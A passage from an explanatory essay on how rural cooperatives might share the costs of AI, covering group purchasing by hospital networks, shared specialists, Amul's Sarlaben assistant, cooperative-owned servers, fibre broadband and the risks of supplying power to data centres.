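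Nobody would normally build a second power line beside a cooperative's first one, so farmers who joined had nowhere else to buy electricity, and the cooperative could count on their monthly bills for the 25 years it took to repay the loan. A kilowatt-hour also ran a milking machine the same way in 1938 as in 1958, so members never had to choose between versions. The REA supplied cheap long-term loans and engineers to guide boards of farmers who had never run a utility.

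AI has few of the conditions that helped electric and telephone cooperatives. A member who dislikes the cooperative's chatbot can switch to a competitor's in a minute, and the products change every few months. Most of the cost is subscriptions and salaries, which leave a lender nothing to repossess. Outside expertise would be the easiest condition to recreate, since a public agency could test products and write model contracts for cooperatives. No federal agency seems to have that job now.

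Like a power line, AI has some costs that stay about the same however many people share them, such as checking whether a product works or hiring someone who understands it. A cooperative can help most with these costs.

### Buying as a group

Selling software to a hospital takes demonstrations, a security review and a contract, and a small hospital needs nearly as much of the salesperson's time as a large one. Suppose each contract costs the supplier $20,000 to sell. If thirty small hospitals sign one contract together, the cost falls to about $667 per hospital, and they can ask for much of the saving as a discount.

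Dennis Goebel, who runs the hospital in Bowman, North Dakota, says in OPB's *How rural hospitals are banding together to survive* (2025) that suppliers "probably wouldn’t be talking to us if we’re by ourselves". His hospital belongs to a network whose members serve about two-thirds of rural North Dakotans. Cibolo Health, which organises such networks, started in North Dakota and now has them in 11 states, according to UW–Madison Extension. In September 2025 it named Avo as its preferred AI supplier. Member hospitals and clinics can buy software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients and helps with charts and billing. The companies announced this themselves, and neither seems to have published any savings since.

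Group buying is weaker if members can leave. The hospitals described in Rural Health Value's *The Rural Collaborative* jointly buy AI for billing, and each may opt in or out at any time. That protects a hospital from a bad deal but prevents the group from promising a supplier a fixed number of customers.

Large suppliers may offer discounts to customers who don't buy through a group. Microsoft gives eligible independent rural hospitals 60% off its clinical assistant (Pennic, 2026, *Pivot Point Consulting Partners With Microsoft Rural Health Resiliency Program*). To be useful to these hospitals, a cooperative would have to beat that price or protect its members if Microsoft withdrew the offer. Households and very small firms have less to gain from group buying because they can already get a chatbot free or for about $20 a month without talking to a salesperson.

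### One specialist for forty clinics

Suppose an AI specialist costs $120,000 a year and works 220 days. These invented numbers illustrate what happens as more clinics share the post.

| Clinics sharing | Yearly cost for each | Days for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120,000 | 220 |
| 10 | $12,000 | 22 |
| 40 | $3,000 | 5.5 |
| 100 | $1,200 | 2.2 |

Clinics that share a specialist save money on work that every clinic needs done in the same way. For other work, sharing only lets each clinic buy a small amount of time, because the specialist's rate is $545 a day whether a clinic employs them alone or with 39 others. If it takes 30 days to test the available note-taking software and negotiate the privacy terms, the specialist does that once for all 40 clinics and still has 4.75 days for each. A clinic that bought those 30 days alone would pay about $16,400.

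Work that differs from clinic to clinic gets no such saving, and travel reduces the time available for it. If the average clinic is two hours' drive away, three visits a year take 12 hours of driving, or a day and a half of the clinic's 4.75 days. The arrangement is also fragile. If ten clinics drop out, the other thirty pay $4,000 each, and if the specialist takes a better-paid job in a city, all of them lose help at once.

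Rural hospitals have long shared services this way. The Rural Wisconsin Health Cooperative, owned by forty rural hospitals, has served its members since 1979. An AI specialist would be a natural addition, though no cooperative seems to have published results from hiring one. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which an affiliate, BrilliT, supplies the Virginia cooperative with IT services at lower cost, but the report gives no figure for the saving.

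### Pooling what members know

The most ambitious example of shared data comes from the Indian dairy cooperative Amul. On February 11, 2026, it launched Sarlaben, an AI assistant for the 3.6 million milk producers who supply it from more than 18,500 villages in Gujarat, according to DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* (2026). Most of them are women. Together the producers deliver 35 million litres a day, an average of just under ten litres each, so hardly any of them could pay for an advice service of their own.

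Members contribute data mostly as a by-product of selling milk and looking after cows. Nuffoods Spectrum's *Amul Introduces AI-Powered Initiative in Gujarat* lists two billion milk transactions a year, veterinary records on nearly 30 million cattle and about seven million artificial inseminations a year. In return, a farmer can ask for advice in her own language. According to AI News, she can use an app or, if she has only a basic phone, make a voice call.

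The app has been downloaded over a million times. Even if every download were by a different member, fewer than 30% of members would have it. Amul does not seem to have published evidence that the advice raises milk yields or incomes. It also had help from India's technology ministry and a foundation, and it works in a state far more densely populated than Floyd County. Amul is good evidence that a cooperative can build such a tool for very small producers, but weak evidence that the tool benefits them or would work in sparse places.

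Clinics could also use pooled records for a simpler purpose, finding out whether a product works on their patients. If a clinic has 100 missed appointments a year and software correctly predicts 70 of them, that 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way from chance alone. The clinic could not tell a mediocre product from a good one. Forty such clinics, with 4,000 missed appointments between them, would have a margin of about 1.4 points.

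First they would have to agree on what counts as a missed appointment and get forty record systems to match. Amul never had that problem, because it recorded the data itself. Members also have to trust each other with their data. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, distinguish the cooperative, in which members control their data democratically, from the data trust, in which trustees manage it for them. Voting takes more effort than leaving decisions to trustees, and a patient who has never been to a meeting may see little difference between the two. Health data cooperatives exist, including MIDATA in Switzerland, which Scholz and Tortorici (2025) offer as a model in *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI*.

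### Owning the computers

A cooperative can also run AI itself. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and Gooding, 2025) describes READ-COOP, a European cooperative that develops and hosts Transkribus, software that turns images of historical documents, including handwritten ones, into text. Archives and scholars work with old scripts and languages that a large AI company has little commercial reason to support. The same might be true of a rural dialect or a local crop disease.

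Owning a server is harder to justify financially for general office work. In another invented example, a server that can run an open model (one that anybody may download) costs $200,000 and lasts four years. Electricity, repairs and staff time add $30,000 a year, bringing the annual cost to $80,000. A commercial host charges $2 per million tokens for the same model. If forty clinics each use 100 million tokens a year, the host would charge them $8,000 in total, a tenth of the cost of the server. The server breaks even only if each clinic uses a billion tokens a year.

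A billion tokens is far more than a clinic would need for questions and letters. But if an AI agent used two million tokens on each office task, a clinic would reach a billion with 500 tasks a year, or about two every working day. Owning the computer could therefore make sense for groups that give agents a lot of work, provided one server can handle it and the price of buying AI services doesn't fall.

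Apart from cost, running an open model on the group's own machine keeps patient records inside the network and prevents a supplier from retiring the version that staff have learned to use. But the members have to secure the machine and replace the model when better ones appear, which a commercial service would do for them. A group can also run an open model on a rented computer, which gives it control over the version without a $200,000 purchase. Most small rural groups would probably do better to buy a service, at least until they know how much they use.

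Merk (2026) argues in *Cooperative Data Centers* that cooperative data centres can form when members save money, share risks and trust one another, but that they tend to leave member ownership as costs rise and the market consolidates. Merk draws on GAD, a computing company that German cooperative banks owned. GAD merged into a joint-stock company in 2015.

### Cooperatives that built fibre

Rural cooperatives have made much more progress with fibre internet than with AI, probably because fibre cables, like power lines, last for decades and can hang on the same poles. CoBank, which lends to cooperatives, also credits their experience of investing in long-lived networks and their good local reputations. More than 200 of the country's nearly 900 electric cooperatives are now involved in broadband, according to NRECA's *Co-ops Urge Course Correction in New BEAD Funding Round*. NRECA's *2025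 Broadband Annual Report* (2026) reports that the 128 organisations in its broadband programme serve about a million subscribers in 31 states.

The best figures on costs come from NRTC's *Rural Broadband Benchmarking Report* (2025), a survey of 78 electric cooperatives by a cooperative that supplies them with technology. The median project covers 2,800 miles of fibre, takes five years and costs $110 million. The cost for each home or business the cable passes is about $5,400 where there are fewer than eight per mile, close to the estimate for Floyd, and about $2,100 where there are more than 15.

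Across the survey, the median construction cost is $4,100 per location, and 48% of households subscribe. That is about $8,500 per subscriber. At around $72 a month, subscribers' bills would take almost ten years to cover construction, not counting running costs. Every cooperative in the survey had at least one grant, and 84% had two or more.

Small telephone companies, many of them cooperatives, have also upgraded their networks. NTCA, their trade association, found in 2025 that 92% of responding members' customers could get at least 100 megabits per second, and 79% could get a gigabit.

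Federal rules have discouraged some cooperatives from building more. Sixty-two electric cooperatives won provisional BEAD grants, but the government then required recipients to accept limits on what they charge other companies to use their poles. The limits apply across a cooperative's entire territory, including areas the grant does not pay for. Delta-Montrose Electric in western Colorado gave back $1.8 million that would have connected 180 locations, according to ILSR's *Rural Cooperatives Frustrated With NTIA BEAD Changes*. ILSR, which campaigns for locally owned networks, says elsewhere that a third of rural electric cooperatives are pulling out of their fibre awards.

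The returned grant was worth $10,000 per location. Colorado awarded Amazon's satellite service $25.4 million for 42,252 locations, about $600 each. NRECA correctly objects that fibre will last longer and can carry more as demand grows, but that does not settle whether fibre is worth the extra $9,400 for a particular ranch.

### Selling power to data centres

Supplying power to data centres is now some rural cooperatives' largest connection to the AI industry. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative serves parts of 22 Virginia counties through 182,000 connections, and its members have never used more than 1,204 megawatts at once. Large users have asked it for 20,000 megawatts by 2040. By August 2025 it had signed construction agreements for 4,500 megawatts of that, according to its *2025 Large Load Adjustment* (2025). NOVEC, a neighbouring cooperative in the more built-up north of the state, expects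 peak demand from its data centres to rise from 1,387 megawatts in 2025 to 13,140 in 2040.

A customer of that size can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs, but bills can end up higher than before if it leaves. The invented utility's price fell from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 9 when a data centre doubled its sales. If the data centre leaves while the utility is still paying $40 million a year for the new lines and power stations, the utility has to spread $100 million of annual fixed costs over its original billion kilowatt-hours. The price rises to 14 cents, which is four cents more than members paid before the data centre arrived.

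Big Rivers Electric, a cooperative in western Kentucky that generates power for three local cooperatives, earned $360 million a year from two aluminium smelters, about 64% of its electricity revenue, according to Power Magazine's *Idling of Two Coal-Fired Plants Will Cost Jobs*. The smelters stayed open, but their owner found cheaper power on the open market and let the contracts end, one in August 2013 and the other in January 2014.

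After the first contract ended, one of the three local cooperatives told its customers that bills would rise by more than 20%, or about $22 a month, according to WKMS. After the second ended, the state allowed Big Rivers to collect 14% more from its remaining customers, half of what it had requested. The Associated Press (2014) put the increase at about $15 a month for a household once reserve funds ran out. Big Rivers also planned to idle two coal plants, which affected 188 jobs.

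WREA's *Wyoming Cooperative Large Load Solutions* (2026), a working paper by the state's electric cooperatives, reports that several power cooperatives got into severe trouble after large customers left, and some went bankrupt. Cooperatives now ask large customers for a lot of money in advance. Tri-State, which supplies some of Wyoming's cooperatives, was seeking federal approval in spring 2026 for a rule that includes a deposit of about $1.87 million per megawatt, or $561 million for a 300-megawatt data centre. Large users had paid Rappahannock Electric Cooperative $345 million by the end of 2025. Rappahannock also set up a separate company to buy power for data centres, so that swings in the wholesale price would not reach other members.

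These protections cover local wires better than they cover power stations. Viswanath (2026), in *Key considerations for serving large loads*, puts the average supply contract at about 15 years, but the newer of the Kentucky plants was 30 years old when Big Rivers idled it. A generation cooperative that builds a plant for a data centre therefore needs either another customer for the second half of the plant's life or enough money from the first customer to pay the plant off early. Viswanath also warns that data-centre companies often have greater resources than the cooperatives that supply them, which makes it harder for the cooperatives to insist on such terms.

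### Limits, and the advocates' replies

No rural cooperative could come close to affording to train a leading AI model. Rappahannock, one of the larger ones, has total assets of $1.9 billion, but more than half of that is poles, wires and other equipment that it could not sell without cutting off its members. READ-COOP and Amul built specialised tools, which cost much less.

Rural hospitals often lack the patient numbers, technical staff and money to adapt even a bought model, according to AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a hospital association paper that Microsoft sponsored. Pooling gives hospitals enough patients and makes a specialist's salary affordable, but it does not give the board the knowledge to judge whether the specialist is any good. The REA dealt with that problem by approving managers and auditing accounts.

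Cooperatives also decide slowly. A board that consults its members, invites bids and votes might take nine months to choose a product. That delay hardly matters for a cable that will last for decades, but an AI product could be out of date before members start using it. Short contracts would help, and so would letting staff choose products within a budget.

The hardest objection to answer is that software companies already spread their engineers' salaries across their customers, who don't have to help run the company. A cooperative therefore has to offer something these companies don't.

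Scholz and Tortorici argue that a cooperative gives its members control, because they can vote on how AI uses their data and what it should do for them. Amul and READ-COOP can offer much of this control because they run their own tools. A cooperative that resells another company's chatbot can change suppliers but has little say over how the chatbot behaves. One supporter, a contributor to Hypha's *The Other AI*, left a discussion of cooperative AI wanting to see more experiments in practice, including failed ones.

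Advocates have better evidence on trust. Cooperatives in the NRTC survey had a median net promoter score of 88, against −3 for American internet providers in general. The score is the percentage of customers who put their likelihood of recommending a company at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who put it at 6 or below. Only 40% of the cooperatives track it, and those may be the ones with the happiest customers, but the gap is 91 points. People who distrust AI companies might take advice about AI from a cooperative that already restores their power after storms.

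The argument that cooperatives keep money local depends on what they sell. If a cooperative resells a $20 subscription for $22, the $20 still goes to the AI company. If it employs a trainer who lives nearby, most of the salary stays in the area. About half of the cooperatives in the NRTC survey have more than 25,000 electric meters. A cooperative with 25,000 meters could pay a trainer $120,000 a year for $4.80 per meter, and the trainer could use its existing offices, billing systems and meetings. Unlike the REA's travelling shows, an AI trainer would bring an electric cooperative hardly any extra revenue, so its members would have to want the service enough to pay for it.
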